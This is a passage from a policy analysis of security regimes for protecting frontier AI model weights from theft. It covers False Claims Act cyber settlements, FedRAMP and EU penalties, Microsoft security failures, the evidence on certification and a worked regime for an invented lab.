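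Half of the $13 million was restitution, so ILC paid about twice the government's estimated loss, not three times. The settlement averages about $1.9 million a year over the period.

### The settlements since 2021

The Justice Department announced its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative on 6 October 2021, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*. The department has since stopped using the name but has continued to bring cases. ILC was the 17th settlement by Arnold & Porter's count, and Johnson Controls settled ten days later. The table lists 14 of the settlements. "No" in the breach column means the government's published allegations don't describe a breach.

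| Defendant | Date | Sum | Alleged failure | Breach alleged? | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misstated its compliance | No | Former employee |
| Guidehouse and Nan McKay | June 2024 | $11.3 million | Didn't protect rental-aid applicants' data | Yes, some data appeared online | Firm owned by a former employee |
| Penn State | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Missing controls and repair plans | No | Former laboratory information chief |
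| Health Net and Centene | February 2025 | $11.3 million | False yearly certifications | No | Government |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Missing controls, inflated score | No | Whistleblower |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | No security plan for a system used on 29 contracts | No | Former engineering director |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene sequencers with vulnerable software | No | Former director |
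| Aero Turbine and Gallant | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Missing controls; gave defense files to an Egyptian company | Unauthorized sharing, no hacking | The companies themselves |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | No antivirus software, false score | No | Two former security staff |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | $421,234 | Poorly protected drawings | No | Former quality manager |
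| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Missing controls, inflated score | No | Government assessors |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | Missing controls | No | Former employee |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Missing plans, controls and assessments | No | Former security director |
| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | $5 million | Poor records and access control | No | Two whistleblowers |

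Whistleblowers began 11 of Arnold & Porter's 17 cases. Many had held jobs where they could see the gap between what their employer reported and what it did. The Raytheon whistleblower had been a director of engineering, according to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. The Penn State whistleblower had been chief information officer of its research laboratory, according to SecurityWeek's *Penn State Settles for $1.25M Over Failure to Comply*. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, two former members of Georgia Tech's security team challenged a score of 98, which the government called false because it described a "fictitious" environment.

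Government assessors from DIBCAC scored LOGZONE at minus 170 in February 2024, more than two years after the company had reported a perfect 110, according to National Law Review's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*. Health Net, which ran health benefits for military families, allegedly ignored warnings from outside auditors and its own audit department, according to the Department of Justice's *Health Net Federal Services, LLC and Centene Corporation Agree to Pay*.

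Cases also take a long time. The Honeywell whistleblower sued in 2022, and the case settled in September 2026. Illumina's case, filed in September 2023, took almost two years, according to Hogan Lovells' *Recent Developments in FCA Cybersecurity Enforcement for Government Contractors*. A penalty that arrives four years later can deter other companies, but it doesn't protect a lab whose weights are exposed now.

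The sums are also fairly small. The Department of Justice recovered just over $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, according to its fact sheet *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments*. That is less than 1% of the $6.8 billion in False Claims Act settlements and judgments that year, although the total includes large judgments still on appeal, according to TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Raytheon's $8.4 million settlement was less than its parent company's hourly revenue.

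A rough calculation suggests that the deterrent may be weak for an ordinary supplier. Suppose 20,000 companies hold protected defense information and half of them fall short. Arnold & Porter counted ten settlements involving the 7012 clause, so the government has caught about one in 1,000 of the noncompliant companies in five years. At the 2025 average of $5.8 million per settlement, each noncompliant company's expected penalty is about $5,800, far less than the cost of the missing controls. Legal fees, bad publicity and whistleblower suits that are still sealed would raise that figure, but probably not above the cost of the controls.

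The odds would be quite different for AI labs, because a regulator could examine all of them every year.

### Criminal charges

Criminal cases over false security statements are much rarer. In December 2025, federal prosecutors charged a former senior manager at a Virginia contractor with fraud and obstructing audits. They alleged that the manager misrepresented the security of a cloud platform used by the Army and other agencies, including whether it met FedRAMP's requirements. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under The False Claims Act In 2025* describes the risk of criminal charges as emerging, which seems about right.

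Criminal law has one clear advantage for model weights, because it can punish lies to federal officials even when no invoice is involved. But prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and an executive who honestly misunderstood a control shouldn't go to prison for it.

### Losing a FedRAMP authorization

FedRAMP can require a provider to correct problems, and it can suspend or revoke the provider's authorization. It isn't clear from the public record how often FedRAMP has revoked an authorization, or whether the steps it took against ten services after the July 2026 email test ended in revocation.

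Revocation is a serious threat to a small company that sells mainly to agencies, but it is less credible against a supplier the government can't easily replace, such as Microsoft. If revocation ended its federal sales, a lab with $47 billion in yearly revenue, $500 million of it from federal customers, would lose about 1% of its revenue and keep its model weights.

FedRAMP's standards can also lead to penalties for a provider's customers, as they did for MORSECORP and ILC.

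### What European penalties would cost a large lab

Under Article 35 of DORA, an uncooperative provider has at least 30 days to comply before it faces periodic penalty payments. These can reach 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can instead fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include failing to meet the Act's security duty and refusing to provide information. The table applies both ceilings to a developer with $47 billion in yearly revenue and counts six months as 182 days.

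| | DORA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | $47 billion ÷ 365 × 1% | $47 billion × 3% |
| Ceiling per day | About $1.29 million | No daily rate |
| Maximum | About $234 million over six months | $1.41 billion |
| Can it punish weak security? | No, only failure to cooperate | Yes |

The AI Act's maximum penalty is about six times DORA's. But DORA's daily payment is meant to end a refusal to comply, and a lab that handed over its documents after ten days would owe at most $12.9 million. A daily charge would also suit a law on securing model weights, because a lab that had to pay until it closed a security gap would save money by closing it sooner.

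DORA requires the authorities to publish penalty payments unless publication would endanger financial markets or do disproportionate damage. No payment by a critical provider has become public. The providers may have cooperated, and a year after the first designations it is too early to call the power to penalize them useless. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers only since August 2026.

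Whether a fine of 3% would make a lab spend more on security depends on the chance of getting caught. If proper protection costs $300 million a year, a lab that skips it saves money unless it faces at least a 21% yearly chance of the maximum fine. Actual fines are usually below the maximum, so the chance of being fined would have to be higher. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which this developer earns in about 11 minutes.

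### Penalties for weights outside any contract

Liability under the False Claims Act requires a government payment connected to the broken duty. The same developer might sell the Pentagon $200 million of services a year under a clause that covers only the servers holding government data. If a foreign agency then copied an unreleased model from a research cluster that the developer knew was badly protected, none of the invoices would be false, because the Pentagon would have received the services and security it paid for. The developer might still be liable if it had won the contract by lying about the cluster, but a lab with no government business wouldn't face even that risk.

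A contract that covered every copy of the weights would close part of the gap. Damages would still be based on what the government paid rather than on the harm from the theft. Tripling a full year's payments would give at most $600 million, and the harm could be much larger.

A statute could impose fines on AI developers that receive no government money. Like the False Claims Act, it should let the regulator act on a missing control before anyone has stolen anything. It also needs to keep the maximum fine from falling below a fixed amount, such as the AI Act's €15 million, because 3% of a small developer's $50 million revenue is only $1.5 million.

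Taking away a lab's licence to hold weights would deal with the danger more directly than a fine. But closing a major lab would hurt its customers, possibly including the military, so officials would hesitate to do it and the lab would know that. A regulator could more credibly threaten to suspend permission for one site and make the lab move or delete the weights stored there.

Personal certification puts pressure on the people who set the budget. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US executives who knowingly certify a false financial report face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so willfully. A similar law could require a lab's chief executive to certify each year that the register of copies is complete and that nobody can read the weight files outside the approved interface. An investigator can check those facts, whereas a promise that security is "adequate" would be easier to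 sign and much harder to disprove. The chief executive should be the one to sign, because labs may otherwise give the job to a security chief who has no power to delay a release.

### Paying whistleblowers at AI labs

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The case doesn't have to involve a government contract, so the same approach would work for model weights that a lab developed with its own money. The SEC, rather than the whistleblower, decides which cases to pursue, which would avoid an objection to the False Claims Act. A federal judge in Florida ruled that law's whistleblower provisions unconstitutional in 2024 because they let private people enforce public law, and the government appealed.

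Awards would need to be large enough to matter to lab employees. The Swiss Automation whistleblower received $65,291, about 15% of that settlement. The Aerojet Rocketdyne whistleblower received $2.6 million, or 29%, according to Defense Daily's *Aerojet Rocketdyne To Pay $9 Million To Resolve Cybersecurity Violations In Contracts*. An AI engineer with $5 million in company shares could lose more than either whistleblower received if a report damaged the company. But 18% of the maximum AI Act fine in the example would be $254 million, so a law that paid a percentage should also cap the award.

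An employee hoping for an award might wait to report a violation until it, and the eventual penalty, got bigger. The law could reduce the award for anyone who delayed without good reason. It should also keep complaints secret at first, as the False Claims Act does, because a detailed complaint about a lab's security would reveal its weaknesses to thieves.

### When penalties discourage disclosure

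Heavy penalties can make a company less willing to look for problems. The consultants' reports at MORSECORP and ILC became evidence of what the companies knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore think it safer not to commission such a report, although recklessly avoiding the facts also creates liability.

Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce triple damages to double if a company reports a violation within 30 days of learning about it and cooperates fully. Aero Turbine and its private equity owner, Gallant, received credit for disclosing their violations, according to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. But the reduction means little if companies that don't disclose settle for double anyway. ILC did, and Honeywell paid about 2.1 times the restitution figure of $972,628 given in Mondaq's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell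 Settlement Under The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*. The reward for disclosure must bring the payment clearly below double to be worthwhile.

The same problem would be more serious after a theft of weights, when the government needs to know within days. Suppose a lab discovers a theft and thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out if it doesn't report. If the fine for concealment is $1.41 billion, the expected fine for staying silent is $282 million, so the lab will report only if the fine for a reported theft is lower than that. If whistleblower awards raise the chance of discovery to 60%, the expected fine rises to $846 million. The regulator can then keep a substantial fine for poor security and still expect the lab to report.

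Individuals also need a reason not to hide a breach. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a data breach, and he received probation. Adopting the Pentagon's rule that a reported incident isn't by itself evidence of poor security would also help. The regulator could still fine the lab for knowingly leaving a security gap open, but it would have to prove that separately.

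## What approved suppliers failed to stop

Control lists, outside assessments and fines are worth requiring only if they make theft less likely. For model weights, the most important attackers are foreign states, which have attacked suppliers that the US government had approved or trusted with sensitive data. Most of the well-documented cases involve Microsoft. It runs much of the government's computing, and official investigators and journalists have examined it closely, so the shortage of similar accounts about other suppliers doesn't prove that they are safer.

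### The 2023 theft of officials' email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of the US commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and more than 500 other people. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents. ProPublica reported that the hackers had broken into GCC, a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized.

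When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system issues a token, which is data that identifies the user to the mail server. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and the server checks the signature. The hackers had a copy of a key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens without knowing anyone's password. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it work for organizations' accounts too. With the key and the flaw, the hackers could open almost any mailbox in the service.

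Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. The board found that other large cloud companies had redesigned their identity systems after a 2009 hacking campaign that investigators link to the same group. The table lists some of the practices the board found at other companies.

| Practice | At Microsoft | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing keys automatically and often | Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after an outage | The 2016 key would have expired before the attack |
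| Recording every token issued | The mail service accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued | The service could have rejected the forgeries |
| Separate keys for separate customers | One key signed tokens for all consumer accounts | A stolen key would have opened fewer mailboxes |
| Hidden markers in genuine tokens | No alarm for tokens that didn't match Microsoft's own method | Microsoft might have noticed the forgeries itself |

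The government's rules were part of the problem. The board found that existing compliance requirements "do not consistently require" sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens, so a company could pass an assessment with an outdated key still working. The key also belonged to the consumer system, which an assessor of the government product might have considered out of scope. The scoping rule suggested earlier for model weights would have included the key, because anyone who controlled it could control access to the protected data.

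State Department analysts, not Microsoft, detected the theft, using an alert they had written for a log that came only with a more expensive licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought that licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories about how the hackers got the key, but it lacked the logs to settle the question. It still had no answer when the board finished its review in March 2024.

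The board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old authorizations, hold special reviews in high-impact cases, and require providers to give customers access logs at no extra charge. It isn't clear how fully FedRAMP has adopted these recommendations. NIST had already added a control on identity systems to its SP 800-53 catalog in November 2023, which covers protecting keys and checking tokens, but it let organizations already using the catalog put off the change until the next major release. Microsoft started a company-wide security program the same month. Robert Joyce, a board member, wrote that he had seen the company make a significant effort to fix old technology (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members.

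### Engineers in China with American escorts

The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Microsoft relied on engineers in other countries, including China, so it hired Americans with security clearances as "digital escorts". The engineers sent commands to the escorts, who entered them into the Pentagon's cloud. ProPublica revealed the practice in July 2025, almost a decade after it began. During that time, Microsoft held a FedRAMP authorization for highly sensitive data, and the Pentagon's IT agency had accepted its security plan.

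The escorts often could not judge what they were typing. One staffing company advertised the job at $18 an hour, and the main requirement was a security clearance. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious, although he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

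In this case the required control existed but failed. NIST's maintenance guidance said escorts should be technically qualified. ProPublica (2025) later reported that Microsoft's 125-page security plan from February 2025 mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel" without saying that these people could be foreigners working abroad. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the assessor it hired. Kratos didn't answer when ProPublica asked whether its staff knew the engineers could be foreign.

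Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government and that it monitored the sessions tightly. The Pentagon's IT agency said escorts worked in "select unclassified environments" where outside experts helped with difficult problems, according to Fox News. It isn't publicly known whether any engineer misused the access, so the case is evidence of serious exposure but not of theft.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems within days of the first report, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). ProPublica also found a similar arrangement in GCC, which Microsoft confirmed. In September 2025, the Pentagon barred cloud companies from using personnel from adversarial countries and required escorts to understand the technology. Companies must also keep logs that identify the engineer, the escort, the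 engineer's country and each command (ProPublica). These are good rules, but they came after journalists exposed an arrangement that Pentagon officials had not noticed through three administrations (ProPublica).

### The approval of GCC High

FedRAMP examined Microsoft's GCC High, the service mentioned earlier, for almost five years. Agencies and defense contractors use it for some of their most sensitive unclassified data. FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where the service encrypted and decrypted data as it moved between servers. ProPublica reports that they spent 480 hours and 18 technical sessions trying to get this information. In October 2023, a few months after the email theft, FedRAMP ended the review.

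A new director restarted FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the many services in the package. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

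Nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether the required encryption was missing, because the reviewers never saw enough to find out. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions. Its liaison with FedRAMP said the company had no standard to follow for the diagrams. That explanation isn't very persuasive, because FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, and reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail.

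Agencies could use GCC High during the review, and the Justice Department's approval in 2020 encouraged others to adopt it. FedRAMP put Kratos, which had assessed the service, on a corrective plan, but Kratos disagreed and stood by its assessment. The case shows that a government can approve a system it doesn't understand, but not what harm resulted, since the published account doesn't describe a theft from GCC High.

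### A submarine project on a contractor's network

Defense contractors have also lost data to states. The Washington Post reported in June 2018 that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor that January and February. The data, which the contractor had kept on an unclassified network, included plans for an anti-ship missile for submarines. It was about three-fifths the size of the one-terabyte model in earlier examples.

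The contractor had no CMMC certificate because the program didn't exist yet. The deadline for meeting the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 had passed only weeks earlier, but the public account leaves out which of them the contractor met. The theft is therefore a poor test of the requirements, but it does show the danger of relying on a contract clause that nobody checks. In September 2018 the Navy set stricter security terms for contractors on critical programs, and the Pentagon announced CMMC the following year.

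DORA's effect on theft is harder to judge. The 2026 outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft, described earlier, affected providers already under EU oversight, but they were interruptions of service rather than thefts.

### Evidence that certification helps

Some of the best evidence for certification comes from outside the three regimes. The British government says organizations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. In 2015, researchers led by Jose Such at Lancaster University tested the same controls against 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. The controls fully or partly blocked nearly all of them. That is a decent result against ordinary criminals, but a state can use flaws and methods that aren't widely available.

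The Bank of England publishes summaries of findings from CBEST, a British penetration-testing scheme that predates DORA's similar tests. Testers have repeatedly found weak passwords and poorly configured systems, even at closely supervised financial firms. The summaries don't include unsupervised firms for comparison, and those firms might have done much worse.

Public data comparing assessed and unassessed suppliers under CMMC, FedRAMP or DORA is very thin, and breach counts would mislead even if governments published them. Suppose states steal from 20 of 1,000 certified suppliers and 40 of 1,000 uncertified ones. The certified suppliers keep better logs and discover 80% of the thefts, while the others discover 30%. The official count would be 16 thefts among certified suppliers and 12 among the rest, so certification would appear to make theft more likely even though it had halved the rate.

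Differences between certified and uncertified companies could bias the comparison in either direction. Careful companies may seek certificates first, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Companies with the most valuable data may also need certificates first, and they attract more skilled attackers, which would make certification look less effective. The British insurance figure has a similar limitation, because companies that adopt the controls may be more careful in other ways.

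These regimes usually have no control group either, because a rule applies to every supplier of a given kind. If the Pentagon restarted outside assessments, it could create one by choosing at random which companies to assess first. The same team of testers could then try to break into a sample of assessed companies and a sample of those still waiting, so the comparison wouldn't rely on companies noticing their own breaches.

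There are too few AI labs to judge whether a security regime works by counting thefts. If six labs each had a 10% chance a year of losing their weights, they would suffer an average of three thefts in five years. A regime that halved the risk would reduce that average to 1.5, and chance could easily hide the difference.

### False confidence or fewer easy routes

Critics say certification measures paperwork and makes customers feel safer than they are. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, called the approval of GCC High "security theater" (ProPublica). The Pentagon's chief information officer made a milder version of this argument about CMMC. The email theft may be the strongest evidence for the critics' view. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all held FedRAMP authorizations, but Microsoft's identity system lacked defenses that the other two had. Customers couldn't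 have seen this difference by comparing the certificates. The Cyber Safety Review Board traced those defenses to what Amazon and Google learned from the 2009 attacks rather than to a government rule.

There is less evidence that certificates make anyone careless. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval of GCC High as a sign that it met federal standards, but they might have bought it anyway. The State Department used an authorized service and still watched its mailboxes closely enough to detect the theft.

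Supporters of certification can argue that basic controls close the easy routes and make attackers work harder on the remaining ones. The email case shows that defenders can make even a state work harder, but it doesn't show that certification has this effect. As soon as Microsoft disabled the stolen key, the group began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes. Microsoft also believes that an earlier disruption had forced the group to use simpler servers, which made its activity easier to identify. But Microsoft disabled the key in response to the attack, and the board's review doesn't link the earlier disruption to any certification rule.

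The GCC High review also suggests that the complaint about paperwork is too simple. A missing diagram alerted FedRAMP's reviewers to a possible problem, and one reviewer told the Justice Department that every look inside the system had uncovered an issue. Their questions were useful, but FedRAMP approved the service without getting the answers.

On this evidence, certification probably helps against criminals who use common methods. The case that it stops a determined foreign state is weak, and a government that treats a certificate as proof of such protection is likely wrong.

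### What follows for SL4 and SL5

A regime designed for these levels could still require a certificate as a minimum. A lab that can't get certified is an easy target, but certification shouldn't count as evidence of SL4. To demonstrate SL4, a lab would need to show how it would stop the methods that states have used before, including attacks on the systems that issue keys and permissions.

Prevention matters more for model weights than it did for email, because a lab can't disable a stolen model. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and Microsoft ended that access by disabling one key. On an ordinary connection, a thief would have all of the one-terabyte model on the first day. At the SL4 limit of 32 kilobytes a second, a thief with six weeks of undetected access could remove about 116 gigabytes, or 12% of it.

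A limit built into hardware also keeps working when the software behind it has flaws that nobody knew about at the time of approval. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April 2026 alone. Microsoft couldn't fix them as fast as the model found them. If attackers get similar tools, a software assessment could be out of date within weeks.

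The digital escorts show how second-person approval, recommended earlier for labs, could fail. If an AI agent proposes a 400-line change to the software that serves the model, and the engineer who approves it reads only the agent's summary, the engineer is no better a check than the escorts were. Testers should submit harmless but suspicious changes and record how many the approvers catch. If the approvers let 15 out of 20 through, their approval isn't an effective control, even though the lab's logs would show two names beside every change.

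Finally, the lab needs to keep records long enough for a slow investigation to use them. The board recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. A lab should keep its records of access to the weights for at least as long as it has to protect the model. Otherwise, like Microsoft, it could discover a theft and be unable to tell whether the same route is still open.

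## A worked security regime for one AI developer

No government has yet put a frontier lab under a full security regime, but researchers have published several designs for one. They disagree mainly about whether to require labs by law to reach a set level of security, or to fund the development of better defenses and let labs choose whether to adopt them.

### The published proposals

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) works out the legal side in the most detail. It examines seven American compliance regimes, including FedRAMP, the Pentagon's 7012 clause and the rules for nuclear plants, and draws on interviews with 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. It then sketches regimes for AI labs based on a statute, on federal purchasing and on an industry consortium.

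Nevo, writing for the Institute for Progress, proposes that the government develop the defenses first and decide later whether to require them. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is voluntary too. It adapts the rules for buildings that hold classified material, but lets the company's own security chief or site manager approve the building.

| Proposal | Legal hook | Level | Who checks | Who pays |
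|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitch and colleagues: mandatory standards | New statute | About SL3 as a baseline, up to SL4 for the most powerful models | Government inspectors and testers | Mostly developers |
| Mitch and colleagues: authorization for federal use | White House policy and a purchasing clause | From SL1 to SL5, depending on the agency's data | Private assessors; a FedRAMP office decides | Developers |
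| Mitch and colleagues: industry certification | Membership of a consortium | Whatever the members agree | Auditors the consortium accredits | Developers |
| Nevo: national program | None at first | SL5 | Teams from the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA, every quarter | Largely the government |
| Thiergart and colleagues: draft standard | None | SL5 | The company itself | Presumably the company |

Under the federal-use version, an agency that used a model on personnel records would need protection at SL1 to SL3, while one that used it on Top Secret intelligence would need SL5. The weights are worth the same to a thief either way, yet a lab could have to guard one copy against the strongest states and an identical copy against little more than hobbyists.

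The statutory version covers the weights wherever they are, but it may cover too many models because its illustrative tiers have no lower limit. Even a developer whose model took fewer than 10^23 operations to train would have to register it and certify a baseline that might resemble SL3, which seems absurd for a university group with a small model.

A regulator could also begin by asking AI companies how they protect their model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with these disclosures and making the rules stricter as models become more dangerous. The government would know what labs already do before it wrote a list of controls.

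All the binding proposals depend on someone being able to check a lab, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says regulators still lack practical ways to do that. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to labs and could profit from the paper's advice. The claim is still plausible, given how easily the lab in the earlier copying example passed its exfiltration test.

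### Three objections

The most common objection is that security rules would slow American labs and help their Chinese rivals. Mitch and colleagues accept that strict requirements could slow even rich companies. Nevo proposes giving labs the option to raise their defenses quickly when a model turns out to matter. But this works only if someone recognizes early enough that the model matters. Even if a lab can activate SL5 in six months, as the SL5 Task Force hopes, its model could be exposed for six months after it becomes worth stealing.

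Defenders of open-weight release doubt that secrecy is worth the effort. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that America's adversaries are good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive, so keeping models closed would mostly deny the technology to startups and universities. The same month, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. A security rule can avoid that question by covering only models that developers choose to keep closed. A developer could then escape the rule by publishing its weights, and lawmakers should decide in a separate law whether to allow that for a very dangerous model.

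Others, including some who work on the problem, doubt that any company can defend against a major state. Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of a frontier system while protecting it from such an attacker's highest-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

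This is a good reason not to promise too much, but partial protection is still valuable. If better security cut the yearly chance of losing a model from 30% to 10%, the chance of losing it within three years would fall from 66% to 27%. Gekker and colleagues also want the government to threaten thieves with sanctions and other consequences. That could discourage some attempts, although officials often know who carried out an attack but can't prove it in public.

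### An invented developer

Larkfield is an imaginary American lab, and every figure for it is illustrative. It has 1,500 employees and $12 billion in yearly revenue, $150 million of it from federal agencies. It trains models on its own cluster and serves them from three sites rented from a cloud company, one of which serves only agencies. Its current model takes up one terabyte. A more capable, unreleased successor exists only on the cluster.

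Complete copies of the current model sit in 37 places: the cluster, the three cloud sites, two backup stores, an outside evaluator's server and 30 researchers' workstations.

### What the rule covers and what makes it binding

The rule covers the weights in any usable form and, as in the earlier scoping example, every system that can read them or change who or what has read access. Like CMMC, it applies wherever the protected asset is held, but it does not use CMMC's definition of that asset, which excludes a lab's own models. It also replaces CMMC's document markings with a register of copies, modeled on DORA's register of contracts. The rule excludes research methods because they are too scattered to register.

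A training run above 10^26 operations triggers a capability test, and the result determines whether the model needs protection. Mitch and colleagues use computation alone to decide this. Their rule is simpler, but it would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold, so the agency can also order a test below it.

Larkfield deletes the workstation copies and both backups, and gives the evaluator a locked room at the cluster. This reduces the number of places that hold a copy from 37 to four. About 80 other machines stay in scope, including the servers that check identities and install software.

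A statute makes the duty binding, as DORA does. A contract alone would be a weak basis because federal business brings in only 1.25% of Larkfield's revenue, and the successor is not yet part of any sale. Unlike DORA, the statute lets the agency order a company to fix a fault and keeps the existing controls in force until the agency replaces them.

Since Congress may take years to act, Larkfield and the government first sign an agreement. Larkfield accepts provisional controls in return for warnings about foreign spies and help with vetting. If the Pentagon finishes its framework under section 1513, the agreement can use it. The design keeps the flow-down rule from the 7012 clause, so Larkfield must bind the cloud company to the same terms. The cloud site that serves agencies still needs its FedRAMP certificate.

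### The level and the controls

The design replaces CMMC's contract-by-contract levels with RAND's attacker levels, because a copy is equally worth stealing whichever contract it serves. All four places must reach SL3 by April 2028. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, so a lab that starts in early 2027 should be able to meet that deadline. The cluster must reach SL4 by July 2029.

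The cluster gets the stricter deadline because it holds the successor model. Once Larkfield releases that model to customers, the copies at the cloud sites will be easier to steal than the one on the cluster. The stronger protection therefore helps only in the months before release, but that is when the model is furthest ahead of its rivals.

SL5 isn't a realistic requirement for Larkfield's public service, because customers couldn't reach an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a lab close to automating AI research, whose best models are worth more used internally than sold to customers. Larkfield instead has to design any new data center so that it could later meet SL5.

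The control list starts from FedRAMP High and adds the hardened interface and second-person approval described earlier. It leaves out the parts about recovering keys, as well as DORA's duty to keep backups. It also takes several rules from the SL5 draft, with changes:

- **Separate enclaves.** Each group of machines with access to the weights sits in one building, and no two groups may connect directly. Larkfield carries each new model to the cloud sites on encrypted drives. With six releases a year, that means 18 deliveries, which is a nuisance but little more.
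- **Two vetted people on duty.** Four places with two posts each make eight posts. Covering one post around the clock takes about five employees, so Larkfield and the cloud company need 40 "custodians" between them. Each additional site would add ten people whom a foreign agency could try to bribe.
- **Signed code only.** The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, where all software must pass testing before anyone runs it. The cloud sites adopt this in 2028. Researchers on the cluster rewrite code all day, so Larkfield tries the ban on one team before the 2029 deadline.
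- **A cap on outgoing data.** The cluster keeps to the SL4 limit of 32 kilobytes a second, or about a year for a full copy.

As the draft points out, the cap works only if the model is far larger than the results researchers need to send out. If Larkfield compressed its model into a 50-gigabyte version that was nearly as good, a thief could copy it in 18 days. Making the theft take a year would require a cap of about 1.6 kilobytes a second, which is hardly enough for research. Larkfield should keep small versions of the model in a separate enclave with a tighter cap.

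The design applies the classified program's steps for foreign ownership to model weights. A foreign fund owns 8% of Larkfield but can't elect a director, so a board resolution denying the fund access to the weights is enough.

### Who checks, and how often

Government staff decide whether Larkfield complies, as DIBCAC did for CMMC's highest level. The design drops the CMMC and FedRAMP arrangement in which a company picks and pays its assessor. Two inspectors work at Larkfield permanently. Gekker and colleagues suggest this model, which the US nuclear regulator uses at every operating reactor. Six more inspectors visit each of the four places once a year.

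The agency hires private firms to run attack tests and pays them from a fee on the labs, following the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. A testing firm can't also sell Larkfield advice. American law similarly bars firms that audit a company's accounts from selling it most kinds of consulting.

Larkfield undergoes DORA's 12-week attack test every year instead of every three years because its systems change faster than a bank's. It has a shorter test in each of the other quarters. Every test targets a decoy file. Nevo would have intelligence agencies run quarterly exercises, using methods that private firms can't copy. The agency should ask for one of these exercises before it accepts that the cluster has reached SL4.

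Between visits, Larkfield runs hourly FedRAMP 20x-style searches for unregistered copies, and the agency writes some of the checks. Inspectors approve storage sites rather than individual models.

### Penalties and costs

The design keeps CMMC's repair period but shortens it from 180 days to 30 for a critical gap and 90 for a moderate one. These are the example deadlines that Mitch and colleagues give. Some gaps, such as a weight file that researchers can download, must be fixed immediately.

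The same paper suggests fines for critical violations that start at $10 million and rise by perhaps $5 million a day, up to about 2% of yearly revenue. Larkfield would reach its ceiling of $240 million after 46 days, and further delay would not increase the fine. The agency therefore suspends permission to hold weights at the affected site after 30 days. Larkfield could keep operating from its other sites, which makes the threat of suspension believable. The daily fine comes from DORA, but here it also applies to open security gaps.

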